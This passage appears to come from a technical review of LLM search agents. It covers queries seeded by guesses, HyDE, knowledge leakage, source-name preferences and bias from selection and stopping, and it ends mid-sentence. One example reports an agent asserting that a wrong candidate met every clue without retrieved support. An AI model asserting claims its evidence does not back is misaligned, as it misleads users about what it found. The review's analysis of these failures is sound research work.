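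The software around the model also affects whether it searches. *Lost in the Maze* (Yen, Lee et al., 2025) compared several search frameworks on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. In Hugging Face's Open Deep Research, where one agent manages another that does the searching, about 10% of runs used no tools. None of the other frameworks had a significant problem with this.

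### How a guess gets into a query

Unlike "president of Peru 2026", the query "Martín Vizcarra president 2026" already names a possible answer, so it will tend to return pages about Vizcarra, including old ones from his time in office.

Guessing an answer and then searching for it can be a good strategy. A typical BrowseComp question describes a person or thing through several loosely connected clues, none of which is much use as a search term. One or two searches may be enough to check a correct guess, but if the guess is wrong, the results may never mention the right answer.

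Yen and colleagues describe an agent that was asked for the birth name of a person who became a coordinator in 2012 and later won a promotion, had a child born in the United States, and released a debut single between 2010 and 2015. The answer is Nicholas Munene Mutuma, a Kenyan actor. The first query they list is "debut single 2012 filipina actress model business administration", although none of the clues they print points to the Philippines or to a woman. Queries 48 and 49 were still about the Philippines. In one output, the agent named the Filipino singer Angeline Quinto and claimed she satisfied every clue, but nothing it had retrieved supported two of the output's four statements.

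Yen and colleagues attribute this kind of fixation to noisy early search results. But in this example, the first query listed already includes the wrong nationality, so the error probably came from the model.

### Searching with an invented answer

Some systems put a guess into the query on purpose. The best-known method is HyDE, short for "hypothetical document embeddings", which Gao and colleagues published in 2023. It addresses a weakness of retrievers that compare vectors: a short question often doesn't look much like the passage that answers it. HyDE works as follows:

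1. A language model receives the question and writes a passage that answers it, without looking anything up.
2. An encoder turns this invented passage into a vector, and does the same for the question.
3. The program averages the vectors.
4. The index returns the real documents whose vectors are closest to the average.

With $g$ as the encoder, $q$ as the question and $d_1, \dots, d_N$ as the invented passages, the search vector is

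$$v = \frac{1}{N+1}\left[g(q) + \sum_{k=1}^{N} g(d_k)\right]$$

If the model invents only one passage, the question and the passage contribute equally to the vector. The method relies on the passage resembling real documents on the subject, even if it contains errors. For the question about Peru, an outdated model might write that Vizcarra took office in March 2018 after his predecessor resigned. This passage would help find articles about Peruvian presidents, but it would also favour those about Vizcarra.

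A related method, Query2doc, adds the invented passage to several copies of the question and sends the combined text to a retriever that matches words. A wrong name in the passage then becomes a search term.

### Does the method only work when the model knows the answer?

In *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025) suspected that the "hypothetical" passages often contained real evidence the model remembered from training, which they call knowledge leakage. Models train on Wikipedia and much of the web, and retrieval benchmarks search the same collections. A document is much easier to find when the query already includes its contents.

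Yoon and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of claims to check: FEVER, with evidence from Wikipedia; SciFact, with evidence from scientific abstracts; and AVeriTeC, with evidence from the web. They split each invented passage into sentences and removed near-copies of the claim. They counted the passage as matched if GPT-4o-mini judged that the evidence annotators had selected for the claim implied any of the remaining sentences.

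With HyDE, between 27.6% and 83.5% of claims had a matched passage, depending on the model and the set of claims. The table shows how much of the known evidence appeared in the top five results when GPT-4o-mini wrote the passages.

| Claims | Without HyDE, all claims | HyDE, all claims | HyDE, matched | HyDE, unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 26.8% | 37.3% | 40.0% | 23.4% |
| SciFact | 55.1% | 61.2% | 68.4% | 50.8% |

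HyDE helped overall, but results for unmatched claims were worse than the average without HyDE. The same pattern appeared on the AVeriTeC dataset and with Query2doc. Yoon and colleagues conclude that these methods may be of limited use for niche or new knowledge, which is where people most need a search.

This conclusion is stronger than the comparison supports. The score without HyDE covers all claims, while the last column covers only the unmatched ones, for which the model failed to produce the evidence. Those claims are probably about more obscure subjects and may be harder for any retriever. If ordinary search found only 15% of the evidence for the unmatched FEVER claims, HyDE's 23.4% would be an improvement. A fair test would compare both methods on the unmatched claims.

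The matching test may also overstate what the models remembered. When a claim is true, its evidence usually implies the claim, so a passage that merely rewords the claim can count as a match. The filter removed only sentences almost identical to the claim. Yoon and colleagues say they have not shown that specific training data caused the matches.

Even if "leakage" is the cause, it is a problem mainly for benchmarks. A user benefits if the model remembers enough to find the right page, but a benchmark full of familiar facts will overstate how well the method works on unfamiliar ones.

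*(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) tested how the stance of the invented passages affects fact-checking. It used HerO, a fact-checking system that Yoon's group had built with this kind of search. The researchers had Llama 3.1 write passages that supported each claim, refuted it or stayed neutral. About half of the evidence retrieved with each stance was unique to that stance, but the final verdicts changed little. Llama sometimes refused to write a supporting passage for a claim it considered false, which biased the search towards evidence against the claim.

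The stable verdicts are only partly reassuring, because the half of the evidence that the searches shared may have been enough to decide most claims, or the model may have relied partly on what it already believed. In the same study, Llama reached a verdict on about half of the claims without any evidence. A biased query can therefore change what a system reads without visibly changing its conclusion, at least when a separate step judges the evidence after a single round of retrieval. An agent has more chances to go wrong because each set of results can influence its next query.

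### How much search agents know before they search

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines whether search agents discover answers or mainly check ones they already had. It tested six models on questions from four benchmarks with all tools removed. A question counted as correct if at least one of four attempts was right (pass@4). Scores ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% and averaged 38.9%.

On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% without tools and gained 28.5 points from search, reaching 73.0%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored only 20.4% without tools but gained 49.4 points, reaching 69.8%. The two models had similar scores with tools, even though MiniMax M2.5 answered more than twice as many questions correctly without them.

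A model may get a high closed-book score because it knows the underlying facts, guesses well from the clues, or saw the benchmark's answers in training. Anthropic has reported that some BrowseComp answers have leaked into public data. The researchers argue that broad knowledge can explain the scores even without such leaks, but their test does not distinguish between the two explanations. Oddly, MiniMax M2.5, with 230 billion parameters, did much better than models several times its size. The closed-book set-up also differed between models. For instance, the researchers turned off DeepSeek's reasoning but did not control MiniMax's.

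They next studied search trajectories on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the benchmark with a fixed document collection. They called a query "model-originated" if its key information appeared in the model's reasoning before it appeared in any search result. More than half of the queries were model-originated for every model, and the share rose above 60% in later rounds, even though the agent had more documents to draw on by then.

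This share measures memory only indirectly, because an agent can also infer a name from documents it has read. For example, it might read three pages, infer that the person in question must be a certain architect, and search for that name, which would then appear first in the agent's reasoning.

The agents also seemed to ignore much of the useful evidence they found. After a search returned a document that supported the correct answer, the researchers checked whether its evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. It did 32.2% of the time for DeepSeek v3.2, 31.5% for Kimi-K2.5, 30.8% for MiniMax M2.5 and 24.7% for GLM-5.1. Some of the remaining evidence may have concerned a clue that the agent had already settled or returned to more than three rounds later.

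### What happened when the supporting documents disappeared

One experiment in *LiveBrowseComp* removed every document that supported the correct answer. The agent could search as before, but the index contained only irrelevant documents and "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help. The table compares pass@4 scores in this condition with the same models' scores without tools.

| Model | Closed-book | Search with supporting documents removed |
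|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

Every model did worse with this search tool than with no tool. The researchers call the underlying problem *intrinsic knowledge dependence*. They argue that agents guess an answer from memory and then search for confirmation. When agents find none, they neither return to their guess nor move on to a better one, and the misleading documents lead them to miss answers they could have given without the tool.

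The scores show that the agents' answers depended on what they retrieved. A model that relied on its memory and ignored its search results would have kept its closed-book answers and scored about 26%. These agents gave up most of the answers they could have produced. Apparently, an agent will drop a guess from memory just because it finds no support for it. One can describe this as dependence on memory, since the search went badly without a confirmed guess, but it is equally deference to the corpus.

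The better description depends partly on what the agents answered when they failed, but the reported results do not separate abstentions from errors. The grading marks each answer only as correct or not correct, so an agent that replies "I could not find the answer" gets the same score as one that names the wrong person.

Differences between the prompts make abstention a serious possibility. The closed-book prompt instructed models to "commit to your best answer" and make an educated guess when uncertain. The default search prompt instructed them to research rigorously, cross-check sources, "avoid unsupported speculation", and answer once they had enough information. An uncertain model that followed both prompts would guess without search and abstain with it. But the Kimi models used a different search prompt and fell just as sharply, so the default prompt's wording can't be the whole explanation.

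The scoring method may have widened the gap. Under pass@4, a model gets four chances to be right if it makes four different guesses and none if it declines every time, so the measure favours the condition that encouraged guessing.

Yen and colleagues did count abstentions in a different experiment, which tested OpenAI's o3 model on 300 BrowseComp questions. The abstention rate ranged from 1.0% to 32.3% depending on the framework. In the framework with the lowest rate, the program often ran out of space for documents and then asked the model to answer without tools. With so much variation for a single model, we cannot safely estimate how many of the lost answers in *LiveBrowseComp* were abstentions.

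Whether the lost answers became abstentions or errors matters to anyone who controls a corpus. If most became abstentions, removing documents can stop an agent from answering questions on a subject it knows about, which is what the operator of a medical system would want after withdrawing a guideline. If most became errors, removing documents can make an agent answer wrongly where it would have been right, even though nobody has planted a false claim. To find out, researchers could give the agent the same instruction to guess in both conditions, count the abstentions, and check whether the wrong answers came from the hard negatives.

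### Why query words suggest a different picture

A study of real search logs appears to contradict the finding that agents mostly follow their own ideas. In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) analysed 14.44 million requests that outside agents sent to DeepResearchGym, an open search service for research, from June to December 2025. The requests form 3.97 million sessions. Because the service searches fixed copies of the web, the researchers could repeat each query and recover the documents the agent had received.

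They then asked how many of the new words in each query had already appeared in those documents. Let $W(q_k)$ be the set of words in query $k$, without common words such as "the", and let $E_k$ be the set of words in everything retrieved up to that point. The measure, which they call the context-driven term adoption rate, is

$$\mathrm{CTAR}_k = \frac{\left|\,\big(W(q_{k+1}) \setminus W(q_k)\big) \cap E_k\,\right|}{\left|\,W(q_{k+1}) \setminus W(q_k)\,\right|}$$

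The rate is the share of words added since the previous query that occur in the retrieved documents. It averaged 54%, or 49% with only the most recent results.

The rate varied widely depending on how the agent changed its query. When an agent narrowed its query by adding details, 78% of the new words had appeared in earlier results. The rate was 70% when it moved to another aspect of the subject, and 21% when it repeated its last query with small changes. Ning and colleagues counted the rate as zero for any query with no new words, which lowers the average for repeated queries. Repeated queries make up almost a third of the total, and without them the overall rate would be about 70%.

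Over half of the new words can be traced to documents, while over half of the queries in *LiveBrowseComp* began in the model's own reasoning. A single query can count toward both figures. Suppose an agent searches for "president of Peru" and gets pages that mention Congress, an impeachment and the year 2020, but not Vizcarra. The agent then adds his name from memory and searches for "Vizcarra impeachment Congress 2020". Three of the four new words were in the results, so the adoption rate is 75%. But the key information is the name, which came from the model, so *LiveBrowseComp* would class the whole query as model-originated. Counting words gives every word the same weight, although a single name can determine what the search returns.

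Each measure also has trouble identifying where a query's words came from. A word, especially a common one such as "actress" or "2015", can appear in earlier results by coincidence when a search returns several long pages. Ning and colleagues note that a high rate doesn't show that the documents caused the choice of words. When the rate is low, the agent may have taken its words from the user's question rather than from memory, and the logs don't contain that question. The researchers also required exact matches, so a synonym of a retrieved word counted as untraced.

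The two groups of searches also differed greatly. About 89% of the sessions that Ning and colleagues labelled sought a fact, and most sessions with more than one query had at most ten, whereas BrowseComp questions often take dozens of searches. An agent that has run out of leads on a hard question has more reason to try its own ideas.

Neither study ran the most direct test, which would be to change the documents and see whether the next query changes. Researchers can get closer to that test by renaming everything in a corpus, so that they can recognise a name that comes from the model's memory, or by planting a guess and following it through the search.

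### How often an agent gets stuck on one wrong answer

A query based on a guess does little harm if the agent soon tries something else. Yen and colleagues measured how often agents instead keep pursuing the same wrong answer, which they call confirmation bias. They gave o3 the queries from each BrowseComp run along with the correct answer, and asked it whether the agent had spent at least about half of its searches on one wrong answer.

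| Framework | Correct | Stuck on one wrong answer | Mostly unfocused searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 7.0% | 9.3% | 44.0% |
| Search-o1 | 48.3% | 9.3% | 33.7% |
| Hugging Face Open Deep Research | 20.0% | 6.7% | 58.7% |
| SLIM | 56.0% | 9.7% | 34.0% |

SLIM, the researchers' own framework, shows the model short snippets, lets it choose what to open, and periodically summarises the search so far. It answered correctly somewhat more often than Search-o1 and far more often than the other two frameworks, but it got stuck about as often as the rest. In every framework, searches too vague to narrow down the possibilities were a much more common problem than fixation on a wrong answer.

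The 7% to 10% share is of all runs, including successful ones. If every stuck run failed, fixation would be present in about 22% of SLIM's failures (9.7 out of 44) but only 10% of ReAct's, because ReAct failed for many other reasons.

These figures are compatible with the much higher share of model-originated queries because they count only the most damaging way of following the model's own ideas, which is getting stuck on one wrong guess. They exclude an agent that tries ten different wrong guesses, and one that guesses correctly and spends the whole search confirming the answer. The figures also depend on the judgement of o3, which had to decide from the queries alone what the agent was pursuing.

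In the search sessions that Ning and colleagues analysed, only 9% of query changes made the query broader, and almost half of those broader queries were immediately followed by a narrower one. In fact-seeking sessions, the share of near-repeats grew to 43% by the ninth step. This may help explain why some agents don't recover from starting in the wrong place, since an agent that mostly rewords or narrows its query has little chance of finding pages about something else.

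Finding the right page may not be enough either. In 30.7% of SLIM's runs, the retrieved text contained the correct answer but the agent did not use it. SLIM failed on 44% of the questions, so it had retrieved the answer in roughly 70% of its failures.

### Questions that no model can answer from memory

*LiveBrowseComp* measures search without help from memory, using 335 new questions that each depend on at least one fact published in the previous 90 days. It takes recent events from six sources, which cover news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes, and leaves out the well-known ones. In one example, the answer is the title of an eight-minute film from March 2026. One of the film's two production companies is named after a 1970s budgeting method in which every cycle starts from zero.

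Other people then confirmed that each question's answer was correct, looked for alternative answers, and made sure that older pages could not replace the recent ones. The researchers also dropped a question if any of three people solved it within 30 minutes.

Without tools, all models scored below 2% on the new questions. With tools, the 11 models averaged 28.0% to 43.2% over four attempts, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The drop is 25 to 40 points according to the paper's abstract, but about 14 to 36 points in its results table. People solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones. The researchers conclude that the new questions are not harder, and that the models' scores fell because memory could no longer help.

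On BrowseComp, agents finished a noticeable group of questions after only a few searches, as one would expect if they already suspected the answers. This group largely disappeared on the new questions.

If lost memory explains the drop, the models that knew the most should have had the largest drops. The researchers suggest they did, but the published scores for six models do not clearly support this.

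| Model | Closed-book, BrowseComp-Plus | With search, BrowseComp | With search, LiveBrowseComp | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 |

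MiniMax M2.5 had by far the highest closed-book score, yet its drop was close to that of models with about half its score. The comparison is rough because the first column uses pass@4 and the others use averages. Memory may also help in ways that a closed-book test doesn't measure. For example, a model that can't name a film may still choose the right festivals or databases to search.

The claim that older benchmarks no longer predict the ranking is also too strong. The rank correlation between BrowseComp and the new questions was 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. Much of the reordering comes from one model, DeepSeek v3.2, which rose from last place to sixth. Without it, the rank correlation calculated from the published scores is about 0.92.

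Tasks that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for agents. All the agents used the same search service, and recent pages about obscure subjects may be harder to find through it or harder for a program to read. So some of the drop could come from the search service rather than the loss of memory.

A second benchmark, *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), supports the main finding with a different method. It contains 400 English and 400 Chinese questions written by AI agents, each with an answer based on information from 2026. One agent searched the web and drafted questions, another rejected doubtful or overly familiar facts, and a third looked for shortcuts in the reasoning. Human checkers found that 87.8% of a sample passed all their tests, so about one question in eight may be flawed.

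Claude Opus 4.8 did best, scoring 46.2% on the English questions with tools and 9.0% without. On the Chinese questions, it scored 38.3% with tools and 14.0% without. Wang and colleagues write that accuracy without tools stays below 11%, but this is true only of the English questions. Models can still answer some questions about recent facts without tools, perhaps because the newest models trained on some 2026 text or because some answers are easy to guess.

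An agent can also score low on fresh questions for a reason other than memory: it runs out of tool calls, even if its queries were bringing it closer to the answer. Wang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 16.5% of the English questions correctly at its highest reasoning setting and 34.5% at a lower one. It exceeded the limit of 40 tool calls on 75.5% of the questions at the highest setting, but on only 38.8% at the lower one.

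## Which results the model opens and which sources it believes

The agent chooses which results to open from a list of titles, snippets and web addresses. The factor $p_\theta(o_t \mid h_t, q_t, D_t)$ in the formula for agents represents this choice. For the question about Peru, the list might contain an encyclopedia article on Martín Vizcarra and a regional newspaper report that names his successor. Snippets are too short to give much information, so the choice may depend on what the model learned in training about the encyclopedia and the newspaper. This is also parametric knowledge, but a closed-book test of the question does not measure it.

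### What the agent has to choose from

Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, analysed chat logs donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Each query returned few pages, averaging from about 5 for DeepSeek to 14 for ChatGPT. The search engines behind the products also favoured different sites. Reddit and YouTube were among the most common sites in the results for ChatGPT and Grok but never appeared in those for Claude.

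DeepSeek then cited 34.1% of these pages, ChatGPT 13.3% and Grok 1.8%. The cited pages came from more popular sites than the results as a whole. The ranking that Amani and colleagues used measures popularity, although they call these sites more authoritative. Popular sites may also have better pages, so we can't tell from the logs whether popularity caused the citations.

### Identical content under different names

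To separate the effect of a source's name from that of its content, Khan, Amani and colleagues (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026) kept the content the same and changed the name attached to it. In a direct test, they asked each of twelve models which of two sources was better. In an indirect test, they showed the model two news stories with the same meaning, attributed to different outlets, and asked which had higher journalistic standards. They did the same with research papers and products.

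The larger models had strong and mostly similar preferences. Their stated preferences often differed from their choices in the indirect test, so asking a model which sources it prefers is a poor way to predict what it will select. The preferences also depended on the subject. Models chose papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) 96% of the time for health but 19% for computer vision. They chose the retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries.

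This design can make a slight preference look strong, because the model has to pick between two equivalent stories that differ only in their label, and a small leaning can decide every pair. In a more informative case study, Khan and colleagues used real articles on 3,855 news events from AllSides, a site that lists a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article on each event, and asked the model to choose one of the three. When they swapped the outlets' names, the choices shifted noticeably with the names. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and chose right-leaning articles more often when these carried a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name. Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little to reduce this preference and sometimes strengthened it.

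All twelve models were small or are now old, and GPT-4.1 Mini was among the strongest. The larger models had stronger preferences, so the models' size and age are no reason to expect the effect to have disappeared.

### Source preference in real searches

In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models as search agents, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The 4,822 requests were for products, hotels or research papers. For each request, the agent wrote queries for a commercial search service and selected from up to ten results. It saw only titles, snippets and addresses and could not open a page.

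In a real search, different sites offer different items, so an agent may choose one site's items more often because they are better. To account for this, the researchers had a separate model judge which of the user's requirements each item met, without seeing the site's name. They then compared items from different sites that met the same requirements, and rotated each list so that every item appeared once in every position. Finally, they used a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors who have faced different opponents, to estimate how much more often an agent would select a site's items than an average site's.

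All twelve models preferred Walmart, by 11 to 25 percentage points. Ten preferred Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia, which offers much the same service. The scores for Amazon ranged from −6 to +27.

The researchers next paired items with others that met one fewer requirement. The table shows how often agents selected the worse item, counting only cases where they selected exactly one of the two.

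| Site of the worse item | Site of the better item | Worse item selected (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

The site's name probably explains only part of this gap. Song and colleagues classified the sites using the same search runs, so a site whose pages are better in ways the requirements don't cover would count as preferred and win more of these comparisons. When they hid names and addresses and then restored them, the average score rose by 5.8 points for preferred sites and fell by 5.9 for avoided ones. Restoring the address alone caused most of the change.

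To isolate the effect of a site's name, the researchers swapped the site names on an item from a preferred site and one from an avoided site, leaving the text of both unchanged. Every model selected the same items more often when they carried the preferred site's name. The difference for products ranged from 19 points in GPT-5.4 nano to 65 in Llama 4 Maverick. It was smaller for hotels (3 to 24 points) and papers (9 to 21).

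### Two possible causes

Song and colleagues suggest that a model may learn to use a site's name as a shortcut for quality. They invented pairs of retailers, such as Kelto and Varnis, and trained three small models on 5,000 choices between products. The training always rewarded choosing the better product, but in one version that product came from one retailer 80% of the time. The models then chose that retailer in 70% to 75% of new pairs where both products were equally good. When the retailer had offered the better product in only 20% of the training choices, the models chose it in 25% to 29% of new pairs. After an even split, they had no preference. The experiment shows that training can produce a source preference this way, but not that it did so in commercial models.

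The other proposed cause is missing information. If a user sets a price limit and a snippet gives no price, an agent may select the item because it assumes the site is usually cheap. Adding the same acceptable price to both products reduced the preference in all five models tested. Tulu-3-8B had selected the preferred site's product 87.6% of the time, and this rate fell by 28 points. Qwen3.5-27B's rate fell by only 3 points from 96.4%, so the missing price can't be the main reason for that model's preference.

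Telling the model that the site had "no relation whatsoever" to the price changed almost nothing. Telling it that the retailer it avoided was usually cheap lowered its selection of the rival by 7 to 23 points. Replacing a model's assumption seems easier than getting the model to ignore it, but this requires knowing which site the model avoids, and the new assumption may be false.

### Reputation as evidence

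Some source preferences are reasonable. An agent that sees only a title and two lines of text can't check a medical claim, but it may know that NEJM has expert reviewers. If a journal's articles are right more often than those elsewhere, its name is evidence that a given article is right. Models also have some of the knowledge needed to judge sources this way. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), they correctly classified over 90% of the news sites that a rating service considered highly credible or not credible. But compared with a second service, they overrated or underrated outlets depending on their political orientation.

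The NEJM result fits this defence, since the journal's name helped with health papers but not with computer vision papers. Song and colleagues also found that sites whose items met more requirements tended to get higher preference scores. Even the 68% figure is partly defensible, because their judge counted a requirement as met only if the title or snippet showed it, and an agent might reasonably assume that a hotel has a feature the snippet leaves out.

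In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two conflicting tables about an invented person, place or product. They attributed each table to an invented source, so the models had no memory of the facts or the sources. Eleven of the models preferred tables from both government agencies and newspapers to tables from private individuals and social media users.

But when the researchers showed the social media user's table twice, every model went against this ranking and favoured the repeated claim over the government's, with an average shift of 30 points. When two different users supported the claim in a single table, the average shift was only 6 points and the models kept their original preference. A sensible reader would be swayed more by the second user, who adds evidence that a repeated table doesn't. The effect of repetition could matter in web searches,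 where several results may be copies of one report.

The wording of a credential can also affect how a model treats a source when it should not. Khan and colleagues found that models treated an outlet differently depending on whether its description gave its age in years or the equivalent "established in" date. Some models preferred outlets with more followers, and others preferred outlets with fewer.

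Experiments that state a source's record directly give mixed results. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) told models what percentage of earlier questions a source had answered correctly, and they followed its answer more often as this figure rose. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) compared the size of the response with what Bayes' rule requires. Suppose a source picks the right one of four options with probability $r$. It then picks any particular wrong option with probability $(1-r)/3$, so its choice should change the log-odds of that option by

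$$\log\frac{r}{(1-r)/3} = \log\frac{3r}{1-r}$$

This is zero at $r = 25\%$, where the source is no more accurate than random guessing, and negative below that. Yet on average, the tested Qwen and Gemma models moved towards the source's choice even when its stated accuracy was 25% or lower.

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested the defence most directly, in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*. They asked 13 models, up to GPT-5, questions with numerical answers, such as a country's teacher-to-pupil ratio in a given year. They then told each model that a real news site had given a certain answer and asked what its answer was now. The site's supposed answer was either correct or wrong by a factor of two or three, in either direction. The 132 sites varied in popularity and in how reliable experts rated them.

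How much models changed their answers had little to do with a site's reputation. Across nearly 670,000 trials, the size of the change had a correlation of only 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Newer and larger models were better at telling helpful claims from harmful ones, but no better at telling reliable sites from unreliable ones.

Ignorance of the sites explains only part of this. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models rate each site before answering, the ratings correlated moderately with those of experts (0.41). The size of the change then correlated at 0.46 with the model's own rating, but still at only 0.09 with the expert rating. So the models knew useful things about the sources but mostly failed to apply them unless prompted, and when they did, their errors about individual sites cancelled much of the benefit.

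These correlations are tiny, whereas the other experiments found large effects. One likely reason is that the models in *Whose Facts Win?* had no answer of their own, and those in the relabelling test chose between items that met the same requirements, so the name could decide the outcome. In the numerical test, the model had already given an answer and could judge whether the new number was plausible. The sources were also more alike, since all were news sites. A source's name may therefore affect which page an agent selects more than whether that page changes the agent's answer, although no experiment has measured both in the same agent.

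### Text that sounds like a model

The style of a page can also influence a model, and the argument from reputation doesn't apply to style. In a 2025 experiment by Laurito and colleagues, five models chose between a human's description and a model's description of the same product, research paper or film. The five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, whereas human judges chose them 36% of the time.

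This might mean that each model recognises and favours its own writing. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) tested this with the same data, in which each of the five models judged text written by all five. After adjusting for each writer's appeal to all judges and each judge's general preference for model-written text, the paper found that models chose their own text only 1.9 points more often. The 95% interval ran from −0.8 to 4.6, so there may be no such effect. The test would almost certainly have detected an effect of 5 points or more. The models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin discloses a competing interest, as he runs a company that measures how AI products describe brands.

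He found a larger figure, 14.8 points, in a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which a model answered a question after reading one retrieved passage and one written by a model. But a passage that a model writes about a question usually contains the answer it already believes, so the experiment can't show whether the model prefers familiar wording or agreement with its own memory. Other research on models as judges suggests that part of the apparent self-preference is justified, because strong models' answers are often better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) accounted for this by comparing each score with a reference judgement of quality. Some self-preference remained, but it was weaker in larger models. According to Żatuchin, a 2025 study found no self-preference when models were asked to answer factual questions from retrieved passages, the task closest to a search agent's.

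The index can have a similar bias before the agent sees any results. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that retrievers trained on examples of relevant passages favoured model-written text in nearly every test. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) found that the direction of the bias depended on the training text. The retriever Contriever strongly favoured human writing after training on human-written passages, and model writing after training on model-written versions of the same passages.

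Even keyword search can favour model-written pages if a model writes the query. In *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025), queries written by people tended to retrieve human-written documents, while queries reworded by a model tended to retrieve model-written ones. An agent that writes its own queries may therefore find more model-written text than a person would, even if it has no preference for such text when choosing what to open.

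### How selection and stopping distort the evidence

An agent can accurately report every page it opened and still reach a conclusion that most of the available pages contradict. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures this by fixing a *candidate pool*, the set of documents available for a question. Each document has a score from −1 to 1 that shows which side it supports and how strongly. The average score over the pool is the target, and the average over the documents the agent opened is the *Opened Mean*.

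Suppose a pool contains four studies of a drug. Two support it (+1) and two oppose it (−1), so the target is 0. An agent opens only one study, and it prefers the journals that published the two supporting studies. It opens each supporting study with a probability of 40% and each opposing study with a probability of 10%, so its Opened Mean will average 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

An agent's choice of when to stop can distort the evidence even when it selects studies fairly. Suppose another agent picks a study at random and stops if it supports the drug. Otherwise it picks at random once more, possibly getting the same study. Its Opened Mean is +1 half the time, 0 a quarter of the time and −1 a quarter of the time, for an average of 0.25.

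The proposed correction, Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS), starts with a prediction of every document's score, made before the search. It then adjusts the average prediction using the errors found in the documents the agent opened:

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{m} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{Y_t - m_t}{N\,p_t\,s_t}$$

Here $N$ is the number of documents in the pool and $\bar{m}$ is the average predicted score. The agent completes $T$ of at most $K$ rounds. In round $t$ it opens a document with predicted score $m_t$ and actual score $Y_t$. It chooses that document with probability $p_t$ and reaches that round with probability $s_t$. Dividing by these probabilities gives more weight to documents the agent was unlikely to open.

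If every prediction is 0, the first agent in the example gets an estimate of 1/(4 × 0.4) = 0.625 when it opens a supporting study and −1/(4 × 0.1) = −2.5 when it opens an opposing one. The average is 0.8 × 0.625 − 0.2 × 2.5 = 0, which matches the target. But neither estimate is close to 0, and −2.5 is not a possible score. Xiao and colleagues therefore limit each estimate to the range from −1 to 1 and move it part of the way back towards the prediction. Limiting the estimates first and then moving them halfway gives about 0.31 and −0.5. These vary much less, but their average is now 0.15, so the correction is no longer exact.

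The guarantee also requires that the agent could have opened any document in any round, so it doesn't cover the second agent, which never continues after a supporting study. If some documents can't be reached, the method gives a range instead. For example, if the agent could not reach a tenth of the pool and the rest averages 0.2, the target lies between 0.08 and 0.28.

The researchers tested the method on medical questions from MS2, a collection based on systematic reviews, and on debate questions with a public research agent. The table shows the average distance from the target.

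| Estimate | Medical questions | Public agent |
|---|---|---|
| Opened Mean | 0.174 | 0.573 |
| Prediction alone | 0.257 | 0.240 |
| Correction without shrinking | 0.189 | 0.305 |
| Full method | 0.158 | 0.229 |

The full method reduced the error by 9.2% on the medical questions and by 60.1% for the public agent. However, the prediction alone, which uses nothing the agent read, produced most of the improvement for the public agent. Without shrinking, the correction did worse than the Opened Mean on the medical questions, as the wide swings in the small example suggested it might. The full method also made the estimates less sensitive to the order of the results. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) found that this order affects answers more when agents search than when they receive all the evidence at once.

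If the method works, two agents with opposite biases get the same corrected estimate, so the estimate can't show how much each agent's choices distorted its reading. To measure that distortion, Xiao and colleagues ran 4,800 searches in which they replaced the agent's selection with random choice, its stopping rule with a fixed number of rounds, or both. When they repeated a question, the effect of selection was fairly consistent (an intraclass correlation of about 0.68, where 1 is perfect consistency). The effect of stopping was much less consistent (about 0.10), so a single run is a poor measure of it.

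An outside auditor would find this hard to apply to a commercial agent on the open web, where nobody has a complete list of candidate documents or a log of the probability of opening each one. The target also can't be treated as the truth. It gives weak and strong trials equal weight unless the auditor chooses other weights, which requires judging how much each source should count.

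## How a first guess survives contrary evidence

An agent may be justified in keeping its first answer after reading a page that contradicts it. It may have had good grounds for the answer, and the page may be weak evidence. Before calling persistence an error, we need a standard for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief.

### What Bayes' rule requires

Bayes' rule provides this standard. For two rival answers, $A$ and $B$, and a piece of evidence $E$,

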